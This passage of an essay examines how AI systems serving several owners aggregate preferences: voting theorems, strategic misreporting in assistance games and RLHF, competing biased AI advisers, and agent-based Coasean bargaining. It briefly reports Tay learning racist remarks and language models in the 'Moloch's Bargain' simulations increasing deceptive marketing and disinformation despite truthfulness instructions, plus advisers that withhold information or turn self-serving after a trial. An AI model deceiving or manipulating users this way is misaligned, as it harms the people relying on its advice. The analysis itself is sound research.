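For the last row, suppose that Alice already has 10,000 units and Bob has none, and that each person's utility is the square root of their total wealth. One more unit then adds about 0.005 to Alice's utility, while even Bob's hundredth unit adds 0.05 to his, so a machine that gives their utilities equal weight gives him everything. Nash's solution gives Alice two thirds. It doesn't need a common scale for their utilities, but for the same reason it ignores Bob's greater need. It may correctly predict how the talks would go, but it is a poor argument that Alice deserves that share.

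Voting ignores wealth, but if Alice and Bob each vote to take everything, the vote is tied and they return to their fallbacks. With more owners, the result can depend on the voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), so majority preferences alone don't determine a winner.

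Three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest of the three majorities, and B wins. Owners who can roughly predict the others' votes therefore have a reason to fight over which rule is used.

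The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. In 1951 he proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets four conditions. The rule should work for any set of individual rankings. It should produce a complete and consistent group ranking, without cycles. If everyone prefers A to B, the group should too. And the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how individuals rank those two.

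The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. If the owners can measure the strength of their preferences on a common scale, the machine can add up their utilities and rank the options by total. This ranking can't contain a cycle, it puts A above B whenever every owner prefers A, and its comparison of A with B depends only on the utilities for those two options. No owner is a dictator, because the other owners' strong preferences can outweigh that owner's weak ones.

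### Two owners and a thermostat

Under Nash's solution, owners can also gain by lying about their fallbacks or about how they value money. In the first division, Bob could claim that his fallback is 40, like Alice's, and get 50 units instead of 35. In the second, he could claim to value money at face value and get half instead of a third. If both exaggerate their fallbacks, their claims may add up to more than 100, and a deal that would have helped both will look impossible.

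The same thing happens when a machine controls the temperature of a room that Alice wants at 18 degrees and Bob at 24. Each of them enters a number and the machine sets the room to the average, which is 21 if both are honest. If Alice enters 12, the average of 12 and 24 is 18, exactly what she wants. Bob can respond by entering 30, which brings the room back to 21, and Alice can then go lower still. If the machine accepts only numbers from 10 to 30, Alice ends up entering 10 and Bob 30. The limits then determine the temperature, which is 20 and happens to be closer to what Alice wants.

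The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved a theorem about rules that choose one option from people's rankings without using chance. If people may rank the options in any order, every such rule has at least one of three defects: one person always gets their way, at most two options can ever win, or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking. A rule that never rewards misreporting is called "strategyproof".

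Temperature avoids this problem because people usually don't rank temperatures in arbitrary order. Each owner has one preferred temperature and likes the room less the further it is from that point. Under this condition, which economists call single-peaked preferences, the median is strategyproof. With two owners, the machine needs a third number to have a single middle value, so suppose they agree on a default of 20. If Alice wants 18 and Bob wants 24, the median is 20. If Alice says 12 instead, it is still 20. She can change the result only by naming a number above 20, which would make the room even warmer than she wants, and Bob can change it only by naming a number below 20, which would make it even colder than he wants.

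If preferences have more than one peak, an owner can again gain by lying. Say a third owner, Carol, wants 21 degrees, and her report replaces the default. The median of 18, 21 and 24 is 21. Alice still likes 18 best, but she likes 21 least, because she finds it too warm with a jumper and too cold without one. If she reports 25, the median moves to 24, which she prefers to 21.

The median rule also moves the bargaining to the choice of default, because Alice and Bob always get the default when they are on opposite sides of it. When they divide money, for example, Alice wants 100 units for herself and Bob wants her to have none, so the median is always the default division. They would have no reason to lie to the machine, but the owner with the better fallback would still have an advantage in choosing the default.

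### A machine that learns by watching its owners

Many goals are hard to state, so a machine may have to learn them by watching what people do. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it doesn't know at first. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the model to several people with different goals. In the version they study most closely, the machine watches each person do a task, then acts to maximise the sum of their inferred payoffs. A person has no reason to mislead a machine that helps only them, but when it helps several people, each gains if it overestimates how much they care about their own goals.

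Demonstrations work like votes here, and Gibbard's 1978 theorem covers them even when the machine uses chance. If everyone has a best strategy that does not depend on what the others do, the machine must be following a random mixture of two kinds of rule: those that let a single person choose from a set of possible results, and those that allow only two results.

One common learning method looks for goals that would produce the average of the demonstrations it is given. To exploit it, an owner takes the behaviour they want from the machine, multiplies it by the number of owners, and subtracts everyone else's demonstrations. Their best lie is the closest demonstration they can give to the result. In the thermostat example, that is 2 × 18 − 24 = 12, which is what Alice said. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find such lies quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't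 protect against them. However, in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), an earlier version of the work, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues found that a person in a small simulated world did best by being honest when the other person's goals overlapped with theirs, and by misleading the machine when the other person wanted something unrelated.

The proposed remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people performing them. Each person then cares about

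β × (payoff from their own demonstration) + (payoff from what the machine does later)

where β is how much the demonstration matters relative to the machine's action. If payoffs are whole numbers no greater than M, and β is greater than M, honesty is the best policy whatever rule the machine uses. A dishonest demonstration costs at least one unit, which counts for β, and the machine cannot give back more than M.

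Smaller values of β also reduce the incentive to lie. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and Alice values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The other two vote for her second and third choices. If Alice votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth a third to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, which is worth 0.4 to her. Now suppose that each voter also receives the value of the option they vote for, with β = 1. Honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to Alice and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, among all possible valuations of three options that add up to 1, the share for which lying can benefit the voter falls from one third to one ninth.

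Their real example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the sender.

The condition on β is hard to meet for a machine that will serve its owners for years, because a brief demonstration matters little compared with everything the machine does afterwards. In the simulated world, the strategic person became honest only when β was above 100. The earlier version of the work suggests longer training instead. Each owner controls the machine for T turns, the machine treats each owner's most frequent choice as their favourite, and it then acts once. To disguise their favourite, an owner has to choose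 something else about half the time. If every owner's favourite is worth less than 0.6 and the second-best option is always more than 0.1 worse, no owner benefits from lying when T is above 12, but this requires more than 12 turns of training per owner for a single action by the machine.

A machine that learns from honest demonstrations can also miss a good compromise. If Alice values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, but neither would choose it when demonstrating their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting each owner's choice take effect only if that owner has not picked it before, so that owners reveal their second and third choices too.

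A rich owner may hardly notice the cost of a misleading demonstration that a poor owner couldn't afford. Fickinger and colleagues similarly argue that when voters pay to express strong preferences and wealth is unequal, the amount people will pay is a poor guide to how much they care.

### Strategic feedback in training language models

Many people already shape what a single model does when developers train it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted rewards. The labellers don't own the model, but like Alice and Bob they may want different things from it and have reasons to misreport their preferences.

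Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, to handle disagreements between the labellers who rate a model's answers. RLHF usually assumes that these disagreements are noise around one correct answer. When labellers really do have different preferences, training still combines them, but under a rule that nobody deliberately chose. They suggest asking a jury to rank the answers and combining the rankings under an explicit rule before training the reward model. Alternatively, a model could predict how each kind of person would rate an answer, and developers could then combine the predictions for a representative population. Either way, developers would have to say whose preferences they were counting and how much.

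Ordinary RLHF implicitly combines labellers' preferences by a rule close to the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof for an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Such a model ranks each answer by how often a random labeller would prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

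Under this rule, labellers can change the winner by lying about their rankings. Suppose three labellers rank three answers ABC and two rank them BAC. A wins by 8 points to 7. All five think C is the worst answer, but if the two in the minority falsely report BCA, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7. The winner can also change when all the labellers are honest. If A and B are the only answers, A wins by 3 points to 2. If someone then adds a slightly worse copy of B, the majority ranks the copy last, the minority ranks it second, and B wins by 7 to 6. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common, because language models often produce the same answer in different words. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that collecting feedback is a design problem, in which a developer must choose incentives, samples and rules that still work when labellers try to steer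 the result.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much harm a single labeller can do by misreporting her preferences. In its simplest example, two labellers judge answers on two features, say brevity and warmth. The first cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both, and answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against ¾. If the first pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's total falls to ½ and B wins. She gains ¼ and the second labeller loses ½. In another example, one labeller pretends to strongly like a feature that nobody cares about, and total welfare falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero.

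Making the method strategyproof can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k labellers and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. For example, if one labeller always decides, the method may choose an answer worth 1 to that person and nothing to the others over one worth almost 1 to everybody. This loses almost half the possible welfare with two labellers and almost nine tenths with ten.

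Their remedy extends the median rule from the thermostat example to many features. The method estimates how much each labeller values each feature, takes the median for each feature separately, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. Labellers can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are uncertain, but that gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. The method requires a model that can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which isn't possible in the example because more brevity means less warmth. It also gets close to the best result only when there are many labellers as well as many comparisons, so it offers little to two firms sharing a machine. The method is supported by proofs but not by experiments on real labellers.

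*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies a case in which ordinary RLHF is nearly strategyproof. In the usual model of labelling, someone with a weak preference for an answer picks it only slightly more than half the time, so a labeller can feign a strong preference by picking it every time. Labellers who always pick the answer they prefer can't exaggerate in this way. As labellers become more decisive, RLHF converges exponentially on a rule that settles each issue by a separate vote. Voting separately prevents the manipulation in the Borda example, where a false answer about A and C changed the contest between A and B.

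None of this work measures how often paid labellers misreport. Methods for detecting unreliable labellers offer limited reassurance, because existing schemes for weighting crowd workers largely assume honest reports, according to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026). Conitzer and colleagues point out that anyone who can take part online under several names may gain extra votes. An owner with enough money could get a similar effect by hiring more labellers.

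Other researchers would use payments to keep labellers honest. Under one standard scheme, each person pays for the loss that their report causes to everyone else. Suppose Alice would pay up to 60 for one behaviour. Bob prefers another and would pay up to 10 for it, which is all he has. The machine follows Alice's preference, and she pays 10. Neither can gain by lying, but Alice may have won only because she has more money.

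Owners who do badly out of a shared machine may leave and build their own. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners splitting up between two restaurants, but they would prefer to avoid having several AIs with competing goals, because the machines may later come into conflict. Only owners who can afford a second machine can leave, and this gives them a better fallback when they bargain over the first.

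## Biased AI advisers competing for the same user

Two drug companies may compete for the same patient with AI advisers that each serve their maker's interests. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, the patient does about as well as she would with an adviser that served only her interests. The paper, which first appeared in September 2025, is the strongest formal argument so far that competition between AI systems with different motives can benefit people.

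The model extends Bayesian persuasion to several informed parties. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion in 2011 to study how one informed party chooses what to reveal to someone who then acts. In this model, each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its adviser will respond to anything the user might write, given what the adviser knows. The user sees these rules and decides how to question the advisers. She then talks to them, works out what their answers imply and takes the action that looks best to her. Each provider's payoff depends on her action and on the facts. The theorems cover every Nash equilibrium of the game between providers and compare the user's result with what she would get from one adviser that shared her utility function.

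### Two drug makers and a patient

Suppose one drug is worth 0.6 to a patient and another is worth 0.7. Each maker wants her to have a good treatment, but adds 0.3 if she takes its own drug and subtracts 0.3 if she takes its rival's. The first maker therefore values the two drugs at 0.9 and 0.4, and the second values them at 0.3 and 1.0. Both advisers are biased, but the two makers' values average 0.6 for the first drug and 0.7 for the second, the same as the patient's.

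Suppose the values are reversed for half of all patients, so the first drug is worth 0.7 and the second 0.6. The advisers can tell which kind a patient is, but the patient cannot. If neither adviser reveals anything, she has no reason to prefer either drug. Suppose she then takes the first out of habit.

| | Patient's average | First maker's average | Second maker's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers reveal nothing | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
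| Either adviser tells the truth | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The second maker doubles its payoff by having its adviser tell every patient the truth, even though half of them then take the rival's drug. The first maker would prefer silence. But in each row the average of the makers' payoffs equals the patient's payoff, so if the truth makes the patient better off, it must also make at least one maker better off.

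The general condition is that there are weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the facts:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − U| ≤ ε

U is the user's utility, U₁ and U₂ are the providers' utilities, and ε is the largest mismatch. Collina and colleagues call this approximate market alignment. A jointly owned machine's goal is the same kind of weighted sum, but here nobody has to maximise the sum or even know the weights. The weights can be unequal. If the first maker's bias were only 0.1, weights of ¾ and ¼ would still reproduce the patient's values.

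### Three theorems

The simplest theorem applies when the user consults all the advisers and a perfectly loyal adviser could teach her which action is best. The second condition holds, for example, if an adviser can tell her everything it knows. In every Nash equilibrium, she then gets at least what the loyal adviser would get her, minus 2ε.

This follows from what would happen if one provider switched to the rule that a loyal adviser would use. The user would learn her best action and take it, so the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each values that outcome no more than the present one. The same is true of any weighted average of their utilities. One such average is within ε of the user's utility in each outcome, so she loses at most 2ε by not having a loyal adviser. If ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

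For this to work, the providers have to respond to each other, because hearing both sides is not enough. In the paper's example, a judge faces defendants who are guilty with probability two thirds, and she gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gets 2 if the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 if she convicts an innocent one, and 0 if she acquits. A defence lawyer gets 2 if she acquits an innocent defendant, 1 if she acquits a guilty one, and 0 if she convicts. The prosecutor's and defence lawyer's utilities add up to the judge's.

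If each lawyer acts as though the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the odds alone would lead her to convict. The defence lawyer reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The judge then thinks a defendant reported as innocent is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and she acquits when in doubt. She averages 5/3 instead of 2. A prosecutor who knew the defence lawyer's strategy would speak up, because telling the truth would raise his average from 2/3 to 4/3, and also reporting some innocent defendants as guilty would raise it further. But the defence lawyer would then gain by clearing those defendants, and by the theorem the lawyers' strategies are stable only if the judge gets every verdict right.

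Even a loyal adviser could often give the user only a rough idea of what each action is worth. That breaks the first proof, because a user who is nearly indifferent between two drugs may change her choice over a tiny difference in what she hears, and the outcome can then depend on which provider switched. Collina and colleagues deal with this by changing how the user chooses, so that small differences in her estimates only slightly change the probability of each choice. In each round of conversation, she honestly reports her current estimate of every action's value. At the end, she picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × estimated value), which favors the actions she values more. With λ at 10, she picks a drug she values at 0.7 over one she values at 0.6 about 73% of the time.

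This version also assumes that her information and the advisers' are substitutes, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Honest conversation then brings her estimates close to the truth. Her loss compared with knowing everything is at most 2ε, plus a term for the errors in her estimates, plus log(number of actions)/λ because she doesn't always choose the best action.

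The bound is a very weak guarantee in practice. A higher λ shrinks the last term but exponentially magnifies the effect of estimation errors. Even with two drugs, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds of conversation for 95% confidence that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations may settle far sooner, but the proof doesn't show that they will.

The last theorem is closer to how people buy AI services. The user assesses all the advisers, picks the one that would give her the best results on average, and uses only that one. An employer that signs up with a single provider after a trial period does roughly the same. The theorem again guarantees her what a loyal adviser would get her, minus 2ε, without assuming anything about how much such an adviser could teach her. If she were getting less, any provider could win her over by adopting the loyal adviser's rule,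 and the outcome would be the same whichever provider did so. By the averaging argument, at least one of them would gain from it, so the original situation could not have been an equilibrium.

In this model, a provider gains nothing just from getting the user to listen to its adviser. A drug maker whose adviser she ignores still gains if she takes its drug.

### Testing the condition on data

These results are useful only if people's preferences lie near some weighted combination of the advisers'. Collina and colleagues checked this on three datasets, including ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 of the scenarios while playing an ordinary person with common sense, and treated those scores as the user's utilities. They created 100 advisers by rewording the instructions and having the same model score the scenarios again. The best weighted combination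 of the advisers' scores had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's.

For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the user's utilities were average ratings from real people. The squared error fell by 71% or 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1, and a 75% fall halves the typical error. Weighting all the advisers equally did worse than using the best single one, so being able to weight them unequally matters in practice. The results were similar when the advisers had distinct outlooks, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ETHICS, or fans of different genres for MovieLens.

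The film test is more convincing than the ETHICS test, in which the user and the advisers were all versions of the same language model. OpinionQA, the third dataset, compares survey answers from individual Americans with those of nine language models. Again, a weighted combination of the models matched people's answers better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as Collina and colleagues added models. The data are from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how well today's models would cover the range of opinion.

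In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), four of the same five researchers treated demographic groups as the users. They again found that adding models improved the match, but some groups remained harder to match than others. Among the ideological groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest. The researchers acknowledge a gap between these tests and the theory: the tests measure average error, while ε is the worst error on any action in any situation, so a low average is necessary for a small ε but does not guarantee one.

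The original paper tested the outcome as well as the condition by simulating small markets of up to six advisers. Each adviser was a table of payoffs, not a language model. Each began with the rule that suited it best. The others then took turns making offers that were better for both themselves and the user, until nobody could improve on the current offer.

One of the invented tables shows how this bidding can work. It has three situations, which I assume are equally likely. In each situation, a different option is best for the user and worth 0.92 to her. A compromise option is worth 0.78 to her in all three. Three of the advisers get 0.70 from the compromise. Each gets 0.95 from the user's best option in one situation, but only 0.10 from her best options in the other two.

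If all three advisers start by recommending the compromise, the first gains by revealing the best option in its favourite situation. Its average rises from 0.70 to 0.78, and the user's from 0.78 to 0.83. The second then gains by matching that offer and also revealing the best option in its own favourite situation, and the third gains by doing the same for the remaining situation. The user ends up with 0.92 and each adviser with 0.38, because the advisers have undercut one another as the two travellers did. All three would have done better by agreeing to stick to the compromise, but the theorems assume they make no such agreement.

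Every weighted average of these advisers' utilities is higher for the constant compromise than for the user's best plan, so the condition fails. Competition still gets her the best plan, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The simulations are consistent with this. In every market the user did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, and usually better, though a few results exactly matched the bound. In most cases, adding a second adviser to a market of one produced a significant gain.

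### When all the advisers share a bias

Competition helps users much less if all the providers are biased in the same direction. Drug makers disagree about which drug a patient should take, but they all prefer that she take one. We can add a third option, taking no drug, to the earlier example of drugs worth 0.6 and 0.7. Taking no drug is worth 0.9 to the half of patients who would recover anyway and 0.3 to the other half. Only the advisers can tell which half a patient is in. Both makers value an untreated patient at 0.2.

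A patient who learns nothing from the advisers expects doing nothing to be worth 0.6, so she takes the second drug, which is worth 0.7. This suits its maker. The first maker gets 0.4 when she takes the rival's drug, but it would get only 0.2 if she took neither, so neither adviser gains by telling her that she would recover anyway. If both stay silent, patients average 0.7, but they would average 0.8 if they knew the truth. The smallest possible ε here is 0.3, so the theorem guarantees an average of only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is less than either drug is worth.

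Honesty is also an equilibrium in this example, because if one adviser tells the truth, the other can't keep the patient uninformed by staying silent. But both makers prefer the equilibrium in which both advisers stay silent, and no market pressure moves them away from it. In the earlier example, silence could not last because one maker always had a reason to break it.

Collina and colleagues propose diversity as the remedy for misaligned providers. Their condition becomes easier to meet as providers with different motives enter the market, and the follow-up shows that only some of the providers need to meet it. In the drug example, an insurer that would rather not pay for either drug would fill the gap. It would gain by telling patients who would recover anyway that they need no treatment. It might also say this to some patients who do need treatment, but a drug maker would then gain by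 correcting it. The user therefore needs an adviser with the opposite bias, which more drug makers would not provide.

The paper gives another reason to expect the condition to hold. Developers may all be aiming at the user's utility and missing it in random directions, in which case the errors average out over enough independent attempts. By the paper's formula, with ten actions and ten possible states of the facts, it takes 415 models to be 95% sure that their plain average is within 0.1 of the user's utility for every action in every state. A well-chosen weighted combination could need far fewer. But the calculation assumes independent errors, and models that learn from much the same text probably share many mistakes, which averaging does not remove. The similarity of AI systems therefore weakens this argument.

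Advisers may also know different things. The original model assumes that they all have the same information. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) reports that much of the earlier work on competing persuaders makes the same assumption, which the paper drops. Collina and colleagues' follow-up also drops it, but its theorem guarantees the user only the benefit of what every relevant provider knows. If a drug's side effects appear only in its maker's trial data, a rival's adviser can't reveal them, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the maker's adviser will.

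### Fixed behaviour and a well-informed user

The providers have to commit to their conversation rules before the user chooses. Collina and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that training a model is slow and expensive, and that its weights stay fixed after release. That seems reasonable for the weights, but a provider can change the instructions that accompany a model much more cheaply. It could offer honest advice during a trial period, then start favouring its own products once the customer has signed. Collina and colleagues concede that models of persuasion without commitment may describe AI systems better as those systems retain more from one conversation to the next, but *Emergent Alignment via Competition* has no theorem for that case.

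The user also has to know how each adviser behaves, draw the right conclusions from its answers and choose well between advisers. A patient who takes one drug rarely learns how she would have done on the other, so she may learn little from experience about whose advice was better. Collina and colleagues suggest that users can learn about advisers from the responses they and other people received in the past. They also acknowledge that the assumption of equilibrium is demanding, since earlier work has proved that equilibria can be computationally hard to find even in simpler settings, and they call for protocols that rely less on implausibly difficult calculations. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) similarly treats broad claims about equilibria among many persuaders as delicate, and works out what a user can be sure of when there is only one adviser, which is misaligned.

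*Moloch's Bargain* (El, 2025) provides some evidence of what happens when an audience is easier to fool. It reports on language models that compete for audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. Deceptive marketing rose by 14.0% while sales rose by 6.3%. In the elections, disinformation rose by 22.3% and vote share by 4.9%. On social media, disinformation rose by 188.6% and engagement by 7.5%. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

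These results do not contradict the theorems, because the competitors had different goals. El's models competed to win the audience, while Collina and colleagues' providers care only about what the user does, and their user correctly anticipates how each adviser behaves. Real providers want both customers and influence, and their customers fall somewhere between the two audiences. Competition probably helps most where users can check advice afterwards, as a programmer can by running the code, and least where they have to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

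### Several users with different goals

The original paper has one user, or many who all want the same thing. The follow-up allows users to want different things, and finds that the outcome depends on whether providers can give each user a different adviser. For example, two firms are looking for oil in a field of 100 plots, only one of which has any. Drilling the right plot is worth 1 to a firm, drilling a wrong one is worth 0, and not drilling is worth 0.05. Two providers know where the oil is. The first provider gets 1/3 if the first firm finds the oil and 2/3 if the second firm doesn't drill. The second provider has the same preferences with the firms swapped.

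If each provider has to offer the same adviser to everybody, both may choose not to reveal where the oil is. The firms then stay out and get 0.05 each, while each provider gets 2/3. If one provider revealed the location, both firms would enter and its payoff would fall to 1/3. If providers can tailor their advisers, each gains by telling only its favoured firm. Both firms then learn where the oil is and get 1 each, and both providers end up with 1/3.

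More generally, Collina and colleagues prove that tailored advisers preserve the guarantee for every user if two conditions hold at least approximately. Each provider's utility must be a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's utility must be a weighted combination of the providers' parts for that user. A new user with unusual preferences then doesn't affect the guarantee for the others, though one such user can destroy it when everybody gets the same adviser.

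A provider that offers everyone the same adviser must meet a stronger condition, that its own utility is a weighted combination of its users' utilities, so that it wishes all of them well, though some more than others. The guarantee also weakens quickly if no provider gives much weight to a user, because that user's loss is at most 2ε times a factor that rises as the weight falls. In the survey data on political ideology, the factor for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. With ε at 0.05, even a factor of 7 allows a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more models reduced the factor by orders of magnitude.

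Even in the follow-up, a user's payoff depends only on her own action and the facts, so both oil firms can drill the same plot and collect 1 each. Real firms would have to settle who gets the oil, and with better advice they would only reach the same plot sooner.

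## Letting agents bargain over disputes between their owners

Two firms that want the same plot, or a developer and a neighbour who disagree about a building, need a deal as well as good advice. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase gave the classic argument that they can reach one without a regulator. He discusses a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farm and eat the crops. Restraining the cattle protects the farmer but harms the cattle-raiser and means less meat, so the question is which harm is more serious. The law has to establish who is liable for the damage, because otherwise the two don't know what they are trading. But if bargaining costs nothing, they will end up with the most valuable use of the land whoever is liable.

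Suppose a developer would gain 50 from a project that would cost a neighbour 80. If the neighbour has the right to block the project, the developer drops it, because it would have to pay her at least 80 for permission. If the developer has the right to build, she can pay it not to. Any payment between 50 and 80 leaves both better off than if the project went ahead, and a payment of 65 splits their joint gain of 30 equally. The project doesn't go ahead under either rule, but the neighbour is 65 poorer under the second.

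In practice, bargaining has transaction costs, which is the economists' term for the expense of finding each other, agreeing on terms and making sure that both sides keep to them. If these costs come to 40, they exceed the 30 that a deal would save, so the developer builds and the pair lose 30 between them. If they come to 1, the deal leaves 29 to share. The hope is that AI agents can cut these costs from about 40 to about 1.

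### A price for every nuisance

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) develops this hope in detail. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an agent that can negotiate with millions of others at once and knows, for example, that its owner will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.

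In one of Krier's examples, a family with an asthmatic child lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent sets a high price for diesel fumes, and each truck's agent works out whether to pay it or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents on the street drop their prices to let her through. A ban on traffic would block her as well as the trucks. Krier saw this problem in London, where his neighbourhood closed its roads to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. With agents, a taxi driver could pay to cut through.

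The same method could replace other blunt rules. A health insurer that would otherwise support a sugar tax could instead offer a customer a lower premium if her agent steers her away from sugary food. An airline that can't tell a dangerous nut allergy from a mild one now applies one rule to everybody. Agents could instead work out how much each passenger needs an exception and who should compensate whom. Krier expects people to start with office thermostats and household chores, then move on to planning disputes once they trust the results.

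### Costs that rise when bargaining is cheap

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), are more cautious. They agree that agents could very cheaply do the tasks that make up transaction costs, such as learning prices, writing contracts and checking compliance. An agent can also run many negotiations at once and start them early, for instance by haggling in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. Its owner then has less need to accept a poor offer just to settle quickly.

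But agents make the same tasks easier for all owners. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic help with job applications makes applicants more likely to get hired. If everyone has this help, employers may receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right candidate. This congestion is a cooperation problem, like the two cars' traffic jam.

Effort also shows how much people care about something. Planners can tell that a neighbour minds about a building if she gives up an evening to object to it. If her agent can object to every building in the city with almost no effort, they learn very little from her objection. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to be free. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge agents that crawl their pages. Such charges would deliberately bring back some of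 the transaction costs that agents had removed.

As in online votes, people may use false identities, so a haulier that pays a fee to every resident of a street needs proof that each claim comes from a separate person. Agents may also misunderstand their own owners. Someone selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, and small errors in describing them can add up. A dispute about a new building seems closer to the buyer's case, because the building may affect light, noise, parking and the view.

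### Who holds the right, and who can pay

In the developer example, the neighbour may not be able to afford the 50 it would take to stop the project. If she has only 30, the developer builds when it has the right to, because she can't pay it enough to stop. When she has the right to block the project, the developer doesn't build, because it won't pay enough to win her over. The law then determines what happens to the land as well as who ends up richer, and no bargain can improve on either result, even with perfect agents on both sides.

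Krier accepts that starting rights matter. A poor farmer, in his example, sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash at once. Krier also notes that people tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. That is practical, but any inequality in those rights carries over into the agents' bargaining. Krier says that a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party would have to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. If the billionaire already owned the beach, everyone else would have to make offers to use it.

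### Deals that private information blocks

The example so far assumes that the developer and the neighbour know each other's figures, but in practice only the developer knows what the project is worth to it. It could exaggerate that figure, just as Bob could exaggerate his fallback, or announce a project it never meant to build. Such a bluff earns nothing when bargaining costs 40, because the neighbour won't negotiate, but an agent could try it on every street if bargaining cost only 1.

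Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure fully overcomes this kind of ignorance. Their theorem concerns one seller and one buyer of a single object, both of whom are neutral about risk. Each knows their own value for the object and treats the other's as an independent random draw from some range. If the two ranges overlap, and each party's value could fall anywhere in its range, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

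- The parties trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and never when the seller values it more.
- The parties' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value.
- No outsider contributes money.

The theorem covers every possible way of haggling. In any procedure, each party has some strategy for turning its private value into offers and replies. A broker who knew both strategies could ask the parties for their values and make the moves for them. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, it could have gained by changing its strategy in the original haggling, so it is enough to study brokers to whom both parties report honestly.

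Such a broker loses money. The buyer has no reason to understate her value if she pays the seller's value, which is the lowest price at which the trade would still happen. The seller has no reason to overstate his if he receives the buyer's value, which is the highest such price. The broker has to cover the difference. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the difference averages 1/6, which is as much as all the possible gains from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no scheme that always makes the right trades works with a smaller subsidy.

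In the developer's case, the object is the right to build, with the developer as seller and the neighbour as buyer. Suppose each thinks the other's figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under a rule from *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), both submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. The rule has an equilibrium in which offers rise in a straight line with values:

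seller's offer = ⅔ × seller's value + 25

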